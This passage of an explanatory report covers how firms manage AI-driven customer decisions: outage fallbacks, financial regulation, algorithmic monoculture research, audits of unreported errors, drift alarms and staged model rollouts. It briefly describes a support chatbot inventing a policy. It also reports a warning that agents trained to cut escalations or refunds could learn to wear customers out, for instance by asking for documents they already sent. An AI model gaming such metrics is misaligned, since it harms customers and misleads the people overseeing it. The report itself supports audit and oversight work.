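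The second model needs its own instructions, which the company has to keep testing, for example by sending the model 1% of ordinary contacts every day. This fallback helps less when the first model is running but giving wrong answers, because the second may make the same mistakes. The company should also wait before switching back, because the first model may fail again. In one incident, OpenAI recovered at 2:50 a.m. and failed again at 4:24 a.m.

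*Simple rules* can't hold a conversation, but they could run a basic menu that lets customers freeze a card, check a balance or track a refund without a language model. If the menu handled 40% of the contacts that the software normally takes, the three-hour outage would leave 1,335 customers unserved instead of 2,295, and staff would clear the backlog in 38 hours. The menu should run on different systems from the chatbot. It must also respond correctly to a nonsensical answer, as well as to no answer, or it could lock customers out, as Amazon's support site did.

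Callbacks add no capacity, but they let the company choose whom to help first. If 5% of the 2,295 customers have an urgent problem, such as a blocked card at a hospital, staff who call them first can reach all 115 within half an hour. To identify them, the company has to ask each customer what the problem is when it books the call. It should also store the list where the outage can't affect it.

*Reserve staff* are employees in other jobs who can answer customers in an emergency. Commonwealth Bank's team leaders filled this role without much planning. In the example, 765 contacts an hour go unanswered. These are mostly simple, so if each takes 5 minutes, 64 reserves could answer them all. If the reserves needed an hour to log in, they could clear the resulting backlog by staying for about an hour after the software returned. They would need regular practice and working passwords. A day of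 practice a month for all 64 would take about 512 hours of work.

| Fallback | Hours to clear the backlog | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | Urgent cases wait with the rest |
| Second supplier | 0, if it works | It can fail at the same time |
| Simple menu | 38 | It handles only common requests |
| Callbacks | 66, with urgent cases first | They add no capacity |
| 64 reserve staff | About 1 | They forget the job without practice |

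The cheapest useful combination is probably a simple menu with callbacks. For decisions that can leave someone without money or medicine, a company should also have reserve staff, because only they can handle unusual cases.

### What EU and UK financial rules require

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It requires them to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and test their continuity plans at least once a year. If a supplier supports a "critical or important" function, the firm must assess how hard that supplier would be to replace and plan how to leave it without disrupting the firm's own service. Firms must report an incident to their regulator within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

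DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It included no company that mainly develops language models. A bank that uses such a company must still meet its own duties under DORA, but it has to get the information it needs through its contract.

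The UK's rules are based on harm to customers. Banks, insurers and some other financial firms must identify their important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, meaning the maximum tolerable disruption to that service. Since 31 March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios.

A firm can underestimate a disruption if it counts only the time until the software works again. Suppose a bank decides that customers can go without help with a blocked card for at most 24 hours. By that count, the three-hour outage is well within the limit, but staff need 66 hours to clear the backlog, so some customers could wait nearly three days.

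A bank may also decide that its chatbot isn't critical or important because customers can always phone. That is reasonable if the bank has enough people to answer. If it has cut those jobs because of the chatbot, its regulator should ask how many calls an hour the remaining staff can take with the chatbot switched off.

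## Many companies relying on the same models

A customer who can't get a wrong refusal reversed can often try another company, but this helps only if the next company doesn't make the same mistake. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations make decisions with the same model, or with models that make the same mistakes. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop. Unlike a supplier outage, these shared mistakes can happen while every system is running normally.

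### How one refusal becomes many

The loan applicant whose records still showed a $6,000 car loan could have applied elsewhere if only one lender's database had the mistake. If it was in a credit bureau's file, every lender that bought the file would see the same false debt. Lenders may also buy a finished score, as German lenders do from SCHUFA. A flaw in the bureau's formula then affects all of them, even when the file is correct. Banks that build their own systems can still share a base model. If two banks adapt the same language model to read loan applications, both systems may misread the same unusual payslip.

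The best evidence on companies sharing models comes from hiring. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues noted in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that about 700 companies, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on the hiring-software supplier HireVue in 2021. But companies that share a supplier don't always reject the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined real applications to employers that used another supplier, pymetrics. Companies shared 42 of its models, and 142 pairs of employers had at least one in common, yet very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. Borrowers are probably judged on the same score more often, because a country's lenders tend to buy from a handful of credit bureaus.

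### Why each company can gain while all do worse

A company has a good reason to use the same model as its rivals if that model is more accurate than its own staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms can each gain by switching to such a model, whatever the other does, and still both end up worse off than if neither had switched.

They describe firms hiring workers, but the argument also applies to loans. Suppose two lenders each have money for one loan, and only one of three applicants would repay it. Which lender chooses first is random. Each lender's staff rank the good applicant first 60% of the time, and a model that both lenders can buy does so 70% of the time. When she isn't ranked first, she is equally likely to be second or third. The other two applicants are ranked in random order. The table shows a lender's chance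 of lending to the good applicant.

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the common model |
|---|---|---|
| Lender uses its own staff | 44% | 40.5% |
| Lender uses the common model | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The common model is better for the lender in both columns, so both lenders buy it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of finding the good applicant, down from 44% when both relied on staff. The applicant's chance of getting a loan falls from 88% to 85%.

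The loss comes from the lender that chooses second. If the model has led the first lender to pass over the good applicant, the second lender uses the same faulty list and finds her only half the time, whereas its own staff would find her 70% of the time.

The effect is usually modest and doesn't always occur. In this example, the lenders do better by sharing a model if it is right more than 76% of the time. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring examples, sharing reduced the total value of the people hired by about 4%. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing did no harm or helped.

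*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare there. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that firms can do much better by using a shared score strategically than by simply following its recommendation.

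### Measuring how often the same person fails everywhere

A small loss in total can still be a disaster for the people whom every company refuses. To measure this, Bommasani and colleagues compare the share of people who fail at every company with the share expected if the companies' decisions were independent:

homogenisation ratio = observed rate of failing everywhere / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k companies. A ratio of 1 means people fail at all k companies no more often than they would by chance.

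Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, all three refuse 0.8% of these applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If their errors are identical, all three refuse the same 20%, which is 25 times as many. Out of 100,000 creditworthy applicants, the number with nowhere to borrow rises from 800 to 20,000. No lender would notice, because each one's error rate is 20% in both cases.

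A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that more people are shut out. If each lender wrongly refused 5% of applicants and they all made the same errors, the ratio would be 400, but only 5% of applicants would be shut out. Anyone who reports the ratio should therefore also report the share of people who are shut out.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data raises the ratio. They trained models on US census records to predict whether people had a job, a low income or health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, although the two sets of models had nearly identical error rates. When the researchers compared racial groups instead of individuals, the ratio stayed close to 1, so an ordinary check for racial bias would have missed most of the problem.

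The researchers found mixed results for shared base models. In tests on photographs, systems built on a common base model failed the same people less often than systems trained from scratch. The researchers suspected that the base model's much broader training had kept the systems from learning the quirks of one dataset.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A company that buys its language model from a different supplier than its rivals may still share more of their errors than it expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree 33% of the time.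 Errors were more similar among models with the same developer or underlying design, and among the more accurate models.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, examined how such agreement could affect job applicants. They gave ten openly available models 760 invented vacancies, each with two applicants whose details were based on patterns in real US labour data. They made eight versions of one applicant by changing the name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age, and asked each model 20 times whom to interview. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

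Before the further training that makes them useful as assistants, the base models excluded 5.6% of applicants. After it, the models excluded 17.3% of all applicants, 20.1% of older ones and 14.5% of younger ones. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about skills and experience, which employers want, but shared bias against older applicants made the exclusion unequal.

The 17.3% does not measure wrong refusals, because one applicant has to lose each comparison. Ten identical models would exclude about half of the applicants, while ten models with unrelated preferences would exclude about 1%. The result also depends heavily on what the models are asked. When the researchers asked them to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion was below 1% for every group before the further training and between 47% and 55% after it.

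### What counts as independent

Companies can refuse the same people without sharing anything. Suppose one in ten creditworthy applicants has a short credit history, and three unconnected lenders each wrongly refuse 65% of this group and 15% of everyone else, or 20% overall. About 3% of creditworthy applicants would be refused by all three, which is 3.8 times the 0.8% expected if each lender refused a random 20%. The refusals overlap because people with short histories are harder to judge.

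In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) analysed results from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, but allowed for some questions being harder than others. On the leaderboard with 72 models, most of the unexpected agreement disappeared, and some models agreed slightly less than expected. On the other, with 451 models, some unexpected agreement remained and seemed to be related to shared origins, such as a common developer. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers, so he is partly correcting his own earlier reading.

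Adjusting for how hard questions are can also hide a real problem. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found little unexpected agreement, because any question that all these models got wrong counted as hard. The agreement appeared once they added models from other developers. They recommend explaining the choice of baseline, checking the result against other reasonable baselines and including a varied set of models.

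A customer with a short credit history is shut out whichever baseline a researcher uses, but the baseline matters for choosing a remedy. Using different models will help if the lenders share a flawed one, but if she would be hard to assess with any model, the lenders need better information about customers like her.

### Does sharing shut out more people?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing a model shuts more people out. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof that supports the concern. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one model or 90. When firms share a model, a candidate whom one firm passes over may be the next firm's first choice, because the people ranked above her have already found jobs. Different models can also shut out a candidate whom they all rank second, if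 each firm has a different first choice.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that monoculture need not be worse for disadvantaged groups. A single model may be biased against a group, but a mixture of models can exclude the group too. A regulator can also find and correct bias more easily in one model than in 90.

Their argument about numbers depends on a fixed supply of jobs. They accept that if each firm instead took everyone above a fixed score, people would have a better chance when firms used different models. Many decisions about customers use this kind of cutoff.

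| Decision | Does refusing one customer make room for another? | Can she try elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | Yes | Yes |
| Loan | Partly, if the lender's funds are limited | Yes |
| New insurance policy or bank account | Rarely | Yes |
| Card payment | No | Only with another card or account |
| Insurance claim | No | Usually not |

Hedden and Raghavan think lending resembles hiring because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. This argument is more convincing for a small lender than for a large bank, which can raise more money if it finds enough good borrowers. It doesn't apply to fraud checks, since blocking one honest customer's payment doesn't lead the bank to approve someone else's. A shared model can harm customers of many insurers, but a patient can't take the same claim from one insurer to another. The percentages from Bone and colleagues don't apply to any of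 these decisions, because a bank doesn't have to reject one of every two customers.

Competition offers some protection. A lender can profit from good borrowers whom its rivals' model overlooks, so it has a reason to look for new information. But it has to discover those borrowers first, and Hedden and Raghavan consider this the strongest objection to monoculture. A lender may lend to somebody the others refused and find out that she repays, but only if it uses a different model from theirs. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of repeated choices between two options, separate groups that learned from their own experience were together more likely to identify the better option than a single group that shared all its information.

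### Variety, lotteries and pooled models

Variety among companies' AI systems helps only if the systems differ in the part that is wrong. Two lenders with different models will both refuse an applicant who has repaid a car loan if they rely on the same credit bureau file and it wrongly lists the loan as unpaid.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies joint failure when several companies depend on one dataset. A supplier could split the data and train each company's model on a separate part. If each model independently has a 10% chance of being wrong about a customer, the chance that three are all wrong about her is 0.1%. Each model learns from fewer records, so it may be less accurate on its own. But the paper shows that, in a simplified setting where a perfect rule exists, two models trained on separate halves can have a lower rate of joint failure than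 one model trained on all the data and used by two companies.

A supplier could instead repeat the training on the full dataset with different random choices. This helps only if those choices, and not the data, caused the mistake. The paper finds that guaranteeing a benefit this way usually takes more data than splitting the dataset does.

Neither method can help people who are missing from the data. Suppose one creditworthy applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual finances. A random set of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on that set may then refuse everyone in the group. With 5,000 applicants, the chance falls to 0.7%.

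Companies could also leave some close decisions to chance, which the philosopher Kathleen Creel favours for screening job applications. Suppose three lenders use the same score and approve everyone with 590 or more. Each could instead hold its own lottery to approve half of the applicants who score between 580 and 600. If the scores are evenly spread, each lender makes as many loans as before, but the share of this group that all three refuse falls from 50% to 12.5%. The lenders also learn how often people just below the old threshold repay.

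The drawback is that lenders will refuse some applicants with slightly better scores than some they accept. Hedden and Raghavan argue that fairness may require choosing the people with the strongest claims. This objection is weak if a ten-point difference is within the score's margin of error, but stronger if the lottery covers a wider range. A narrow lottery also can't fix large errors. For example, the applicant with the repaid car loan had a score of 560, which was too low to enter.

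For fraud checks, giving everyone several independent chances has a serious drawback. If three banks each catch 90% of fraudsters independently, a fraudster who tries all three will get past at least one of them 27% of the time, compared with 10% if the banks make identical decisions. Banks therefore have a good reason to share warnings about fraud.

They may do better still by pooling several models into one. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, firms that all used the average of many independent estimates chose slightly better candidates than firms that each used their own estimate. Firms that shared a single estimate did worse than both. A pooled fraud model should likewise wrongly block fewer customers, but every bank may refuse those it does block. Banks that share fraud warnings should therefore also share corrections, so a customer who clears her name at one bank doesn't have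 to do it again at the others.

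## Finding errors that customers do not report

A bank can share a correction with other banks only after somebody has found the mistake. If it relies on customers to report mistakes, it never hears about the ones they put up with, and the figures its managers see may improve as more customers give up.

### Measures that improve when customers give up

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company about a wrong charge. All of them start with a chatbot, which takes 4 minutes and solves the problem for half. The other 500 reach employees, who spend 12 minutes on each case and solve 80% of them. The remaining 100 all complain, and 50 of them also appeal. The company then hides the option to speak to an employee behind several menus, and 300 of the 500 give up.

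| | Employees easy to reach | Employees hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 50% | 80% |
| Average handling time | 10 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| Complaints | 100 | 40 |
| Appeals | 50 | 20 |
| Problems solved | 900 | 660 |

Managers usually see the first four rows, and all of them improve. The 300 customers who left raise the containment rate, and they lower the handling time because giving up is quicker than getting an answer. Complaints and appeals fall by 60% because fewer customers get far enough to complain, although the employees are no better at their jobs. Call counts have the same weakness. Commonwealth Bank credited its voice bot with 2,000 fewer calls a week, but that number doesn't measure how many customers got help.

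Counting a chatbot's answers doesn't reveal unreported errors if wrong answers count too. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), a study of chatbots that gather information from customers while helping them, measures how many questions get a response, correct or not. When Cursor's support bot invented a login policy, that answer would have improved its score. The study also measures satisfaction, but customers who believe a false answer may be satisfied with it.

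The danger grows if a company trains its software to improve these figures. *AI Agents should not be used as customer service*, a post by an AI researcher on a Bucknell University website, warns that an agent trained to minimise escalations or refunds could learn to wear customers out, for example by asking for documents they have already sent. The post names no company where this has happened. It suggests rewarding agents for solving more problems or for causing fewer complaints later, but measuring later complaints has the same flaw as the complaint count in the table.

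### What appeals show about the error rate

An insurer can't work out how many of its denials were wrong from appeals alone, because appeals don't show how many of the other denials were wrong. Suppose it denies 100,000 claims, patients appeal 1,000 of the denials, and it reverses 800. The error rate is 0.8% if all 99,000 unappealed denials were correct, and 80% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

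If every appeal reached the right answer, 800 denials were wrong and 200 were right. The true error rate is 0.8% if all the other denials were right and 99.8% if they were all wrong. With N denials, A appeals and R reversals, the limits are:

lowest possible error rate = R / N

highest possible error rate = 1 − (A − R) / N

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for incomplete data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends them for reported AI failures, where the bounds also widen as the share of unreported failures grows.

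The insurer can narrow the range by having experts check 400 denials picked at random, whether or not anyone appealed. If they find 60 wrong, the estimated error rate is 15%, with a margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 3.5 percentage points

The insurer has therefore made roughly 15,000 wrong denials. Appeals have corrected 800 of them, leaving more than 14,000 uncorrected. Patients were good at choosing which denials to appeal, since 80% of the denials they appealed were wrong, compared with about 14% of those they did not.

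If each check takes a doctor half an hour at $150 an hour, the audit costs $30,000, or 30 cents per denial. An insurer with ten million denials could get the same precision for the same price, because the margin of error depends almost entirely on the sample size.

### Appeals in US health insurance

US health insurers must now publish more about their refusals than most companies do. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collects the 2025 figures from the largest insurers in three markets: Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care (in which private insurers run public cover for people on low incomes) and the federal marketplace for individual plans under the Affordable Care Act (ACA).

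The insurers didn't have to report how many patients appealed. The best sources for that are two other KFF analyses of 2024 data, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The second covers claims for care that patients had already received.

| Type of plan and decision | Year | Requests or claims denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
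|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, non-urgent prior authorization | 2025 | 12% | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, non-urgent prior authorization | 2025 | 14% | Not published | 47% |
| ACA marketplace, non-urgent prior authorization | 2025 | 18% | Not published | 43% |
| ACA marketplace, in-network claims after treatment | 2024 | 19% | Under 1% | 34% |

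The 2025 Medicare Advantage figures cover only the largest insurers and leave out urgent requests, so comparing the two Medicare Advantage rows doesn't show that appeals became harder to win. The table has no row for plans that large employers fund themselves, because no public figures exist for them. These plans cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs.

With the formulas above, the 2024 error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 98% for Medicare Advantage denials and from 0.1% to 99.8% for the 85 million marketplace denials.

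Even the lower limits are uncertain, because a successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. The doctor may have left a necessary document out of the original request. Also, if a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may therefore prefer to reverse the few denials that patients appeal. But insurers can also reject a valid appeal, as Cigna initially did with Nick van Terheyden's.

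The averages also hide large differences between types of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, examines requests for nursing-home care after a hospital stay. In June 2024, patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those. For long-term care hospitals, they appealed twice as many denials but won only 36% of those appeals. An insurer deciding where to audit first should start with nursing-home care.

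Many patients who don't appeal may not know they can take a dispute outside their insurer. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

None of these figures separates denials by software from denials by people. UnitedHealth's NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-home requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. But these decisions were about whether to admit patients, not how long they could stay, so the 97% figure is weak evidence about nH Predict. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny with technology such as AI. The counts would depend heavily on how the bill defines those decisions, because an insurer could argue that a doctor made a PxDx-style denial.

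### A random audit of real denials

The HHS Office of Inspector General has carried out an audit much like the imaginary one. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), it drew a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Experts in Medicare's rules checked the files. If the dispute was medical, the office counted the denial as wrong only when a panel of three doctors agreed that the patient needed the treatment.

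Of the prior authorization denials, 13.3% were for requests that met Medicare's rules (confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). The insurers reversed some of these wrong denials within three months, but those made up only 2.8% of all the prior authorization denials, so about four-fifths of the wrong denials still stood. The insurers had reversed every wrong denial in the sample that somebody appealed, and the remaining patients lost out because nobody appealed for them.

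The audit also exposed a fault in one insurer's software, which failed to send certain payment requests to an employee and rejected a $108 physical therapy bill as a result. The insurer found the fault only after the auditors asked for the file, and said it might have affected 163 other requests.

These results are seven years old and don't measure AI. Some insurers had applied their own medical criteria, and Medicare's guidance was too vague for the auditors to say whether that was allowed. Other companies can still copy the method, but a sample of 400 can miss rare faults. It has a 98% chance of including at least one case of a fault that causes 1% of denials, but only a 33% chance if the fault causes 0.1%. Auditors should also ask some customers to check the facts, because auditors who read only the company's file will repeat any mistakes in it. They would have confirmed the refusal of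 the loan applicant whose record still listed a car loan she had repaid.

### Following up closed chats and repeat contacts

A company can ask customers a few days after a chat closes whether the chatbot helped. This finds people who gave up or have since learned that the answer was wrong. It misses those who still believe a wrong answer, as Jake Moffatt did before Air Canada refused his refund.

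Low response rates cause the same trouble as low appeal rates. If a company messages 2,000 customers, 400 reply and 100 say their problem remains, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. Phoning 200 randomly chosen customers until nearly all have answered costs more per person but gives a far more useful figure.

Experts can also read the conversations to find errors that customers didn't notice. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a trial of a newly trained support agent in which experts assessed 747 conversations. They found at least one error in 25.9% of conversations in the control group and 9.3% of those with the new agent. Many of these errors were minor, such as irrelevant questions, and a separate check found critical errors in 0.7% of the new agent's conversation segments. A manager could not have learned any of this from the agent's average satisfaction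 score, which stayed between 4.08 and 4.10 after launch.

Repeat contacts are cheaper to track. The company counts how many customers return about the same problem within, say, two weeks, through any channel. A high rate is a bad sign, but a low one is ambiguous because customers who give up don't come back either. Klarna's 25% fall in repeat enquiries could reflect better answers, more people giving up, or both. The company can often distinguish between these by checking whether the charge the customer asked about is still on the account.

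### Comparing groups of customers

A fault that barely changes the average can be obvious in one group. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers denied 40% of skilled nursing care requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else.

Such a comparison takes little work if the company already records the groups, but a difference is only a reason to investigate. People who live in nursing homes may have different needs, or insurers may wrongly assume that they already get enough care. Auditing 200 denials from each group would help show which explanation is right. The comparison can't reveal a fault that harms every group equally, or one that harms a group the company doesn't record.

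### Alarms for drift

A drift alarm compares the system's recent behaviour with an earlier period. The simplest version counts decisions. The imaginary card company with 10 million customers blocks about 2,260 of them a day. The faulty update that doubled its wrong-block rate would raise this to about 3,930, far more than ordinary variation would explain. Counting blocks could therefore expose the fault within a day at almost no cost.

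A more elaborate alarm can do worse. Lenders often use the population stability index, which divides scores into bands and compares the share of customers in each band before and after:

PSI = Σ (newᵢ − oldᵢ) × ln(newᵢ / oldᵢ)

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no important change. The faulty update raises the blocked share from 0.68% to 1.18%, but if the company uses only two bands, blocked and allowed, the PSI is about 0.003. It is this low because the index measures change across all customers, and more than 99% of them stay in the same band. A company that rarely blocks anyone should therefore also monitor the number of blocks.

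A count can also miss slow changes. If wrong blocks grow by 2% a week, they nearly triple in a year without setting off an alarm that triggers only when they rise more than 10% from one week to the next. Comparing each week with a fixed period, ideally one the company has audited, solves this. But no drift alarm can detect a model that has been wrong since launch, because nothing has changed.

### Test customers

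A company can also create test customers, whose correct outcomes it already knows, and send them through the whole process. A test customer might have a payment blocked, read the notice, ask the chatbot for a person and wait for the block to be lifted. This catches failures in the handoffs between stages that each work on their own. A single test dispute that stopped at Apple's second form could have shown that Goldman Sachs never received it.

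Suppliers already sell simulated callers for testing voice agents, and *Testing the Testers* (2025) assesses several of these products. One of the checks compares a call's transcript with a list of statements about the expected outcome, and the call passes only if all of them are true. This is stricter than asking whether the caller seemed satisfied. But a transcript can't prove that a refund reached the customer's account, so the company should check the account too.

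Automated tests are easy to repeat, but tests that continue to an employee take up time that the employee could spend on real customers. With fifty varied tests a day, a company would find a fault on the first day if it affected every customer, and would have a 92% chance of finding one within five days if it affected one customer in 100. Tests are much worse at finding problems that their designers didn't imagine, because invented customers tend to have tidy records and describe their problems clearly. A single test is also weak evidence about rare outcomes. The CBS News crew that rented a car from Hertz got no damage bill, but by Hertz's own figures, neither did 97% of renters.

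### Public incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures at all kinds of companies. The best-known collections are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that both take their incidents from news articles. They are useful for learning how AI systems fail, but not for estimating how often they fail.

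*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six conditions that an incident must meet to enter an AI incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit its definition. If each condition excluded 20% of the remaining incidents, 26% would enter the database. If each excluded half, fewer than 2% would.

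Wrong decisions about customers often fail the second condition, because a customer who sees the word "declined" cannot tell whether AI was involved. According to the paper, databases are likely to favour dramatic, novel harm to individual, English-speaking victims. Few wrongly blocked payments fit that description. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that harm that builds up slowly rarely produces an event that anyone reports.

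Trends in the counts are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, so failures could increase while the count stays steady. Comparisons between companies can also be misleading. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched 1,901 incidents with companies' financial disclosures, warns that the databases give too much weight to large companies in English-speaking countries.

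A company can still create a test customer based on each relevant incident and check whether its own system fails in the same way. To measure error rates, it needs its own audits and a log of near misses, such as a damage bill that an employee stopped before it reached the renter. Airline staff can report near misses through a confidential system, and a company could offer a similar system to the employees who check its software's decisions.

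## Controls before and during deployment

Audits and test customers usually find faults after a system has begun deciding real cases. A company can catch some of the same faults before launch, when no customer has yet lost a payment or a claim. The usual controls come mainly from banking and software engineering. Any of them can become mere paperwork, which costs as much as a working control but doesn't protect customers.

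### An inventory and a named owner

A company first needs an inventory of every system that decides something about a customer, because it can't check a system it has forgotten. The inventory should include systems that only apply fixed rules. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for large US banks, defines a model as a complex method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes simple rule-based software. An insurer that used this definition could omit a process like Cigna's PxDx, which only matched codes.

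The company then ranks the systems by possible harm, which it can roughly estimate by multiplying the number of wrong decisions in a month by what each costs the customer. If a chatbot misquotes a fee to 10,000 people and each loses $5, the harm is $50,000. If a model wrongly closes 50 accounts and each closure costs the customer $5,000, the harm is $250,000. The Federal Reserve would probably rank the systems differently, because its ranking depends on how much a model matters to the bank's business. One measure of that is the size of the portfolio, and 50 accounts would be a very small part of it.

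Teams often have an incentive to rate their own systems as low-risk, since a low rating means less scrutiny. They may also fill in the inventory once and never update it. The company can check the inventory against its software invoices and a record of every program that can change a customer's account.

Each system also needs an owner, one manager who answers for what happens to customers, including notices and disputes, and who can switch the system off. Some Apple Card disputes submitted through Apple's form never reached Goldman Sachs's staff, and an owner of the whole process would have had reason to check that handoff. Naming an owner doesn't help if that person is responsible for 60 systems or left last year. A company can quickly test whether an owner is monitoring a system by asking them, without warning, how many customers it wrongly blocked last month.

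### Validation and a test of the whole path

Developers test for the failures they have thought of, so someone else should look for the rest. Bank regulators call this "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve, reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the company to force a change. They examine the model's design and compare its outputs with what happened. They should also test it on data from a later period than its training data. A fraud model trained on payments from January to June should be tested on July's payments, because a random sample from the first six months would not show whether it still works when fraudsters change their methods.

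A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it considers extra controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This makes sense when a new kind of fraud is emptying accounts. The permission should expire on a fixed date, or the bank may never finish the validation.

Some validators only check that the right documents exist. A long run of approvals is one warning sign. If 10% of the models they receive have a serious defect, the chance of 100 sound models in a row is about one in 38,000. The company can also submit a model with a deliberate flaw and see whether the validators find it.

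Even if the model works well, problems with the screens or staff around it can still harm customers, so the company should also send test customers through the whole process before launch. Each test succeeds only if the company lifts the block, clears the fraud marker and lets the next payment through. A test like this at Hertz could have shown that the discount expired before staff had to answer the customer's email. The test is of little use if the tester skips the queue by asking a colleague to handle the case.

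### Releasing a fraud model to 5% of customers

Suppose the card company from the earlier examples wants to replace its fraud model. On past payments, the new model catches 90% of fraud, as the old one does, but wrongly blocks 0.4% of honest customers instead of 0.5%. At that rate, it would wrongly block 9,980 fewer people a month. Tests on past payments can't show how customers and staff will react, so the company first uses the new model for a random 5% of customers, or 500,000 a month. The other 95% stay on the old model for comparison.

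Before the release, the company decides what rate of wrongly blocked customers will make it halt, based on how many disputes its staff can handle. The disputes team has 5,000 hours a month for these customers. If half of them phone and each call lasts ten minutes, the team can handle 60,000 wrong blocks a month. That is 0.6% of honest customers, so the company sets its limit at 0.6%.

Software can't identify wrong blocks on the day they happen, so the company has to convert this limit into a limit on total blocks. The old model would make about 792 blocks a week among 5% of customers. A wrong-block rate of 0.6% would raise that to 909. Weekly counts vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 28 (the square root of 792), so a model no worse than the old one would almost never reach 909.

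The same calculation for a single day gives a limit of 130 blocks, compared with a normal 113. An equally good model would exceed 130 by chance about once every three weeks. The company therefore sets a daily limit of 160, to catch only sudden faults. If the new model blocked 1% of honest customers, it would make about 196 blocks a day and almost certainly exceed this limit on the first day.

Blocks can also rise because fraud has risen. The comparison group would then show the same increase, and going back to the old model would not help. A simple rule is to raise both limits by the percentage that blocks rose in the comparison group.

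After a month, the new model has blocked 2,900 customers in its group, about 500 fewer than the old model would have. Staff audit a random 400 of these blocks and find that 276, or 69%, were wrong. This implies about 2,000 wrong blocks in total and a wrong-block rate between 0.37% and 0.43%, in line with the prediction from the earlier test.

However, the phone records show that 80% of the wrongly blocked customers called, rather than half, because the new notice had no button to confirm the payment. Calls lasted 15 minutes because employees' screens still listed the old model's reasons. The table shows the expected effects of a full release.

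| Per month, all customers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | 49,900 | 39,920 |
| Calls from wrongly blocked customers | 24,950 | 31,936 |
| Minutes per call | 10 | 15 |
| Staff hours needed (5,000 available) | 4,158 | 7,984 |

A more accurate model would have overwhelmed the disputes team. The team could easily have missed the problem during the trial, when the model added only about 190 hours of work. Until the company fixes the notice and the screen, it can use the new model for at most 22% of customers without exceeding 5,000 hours.

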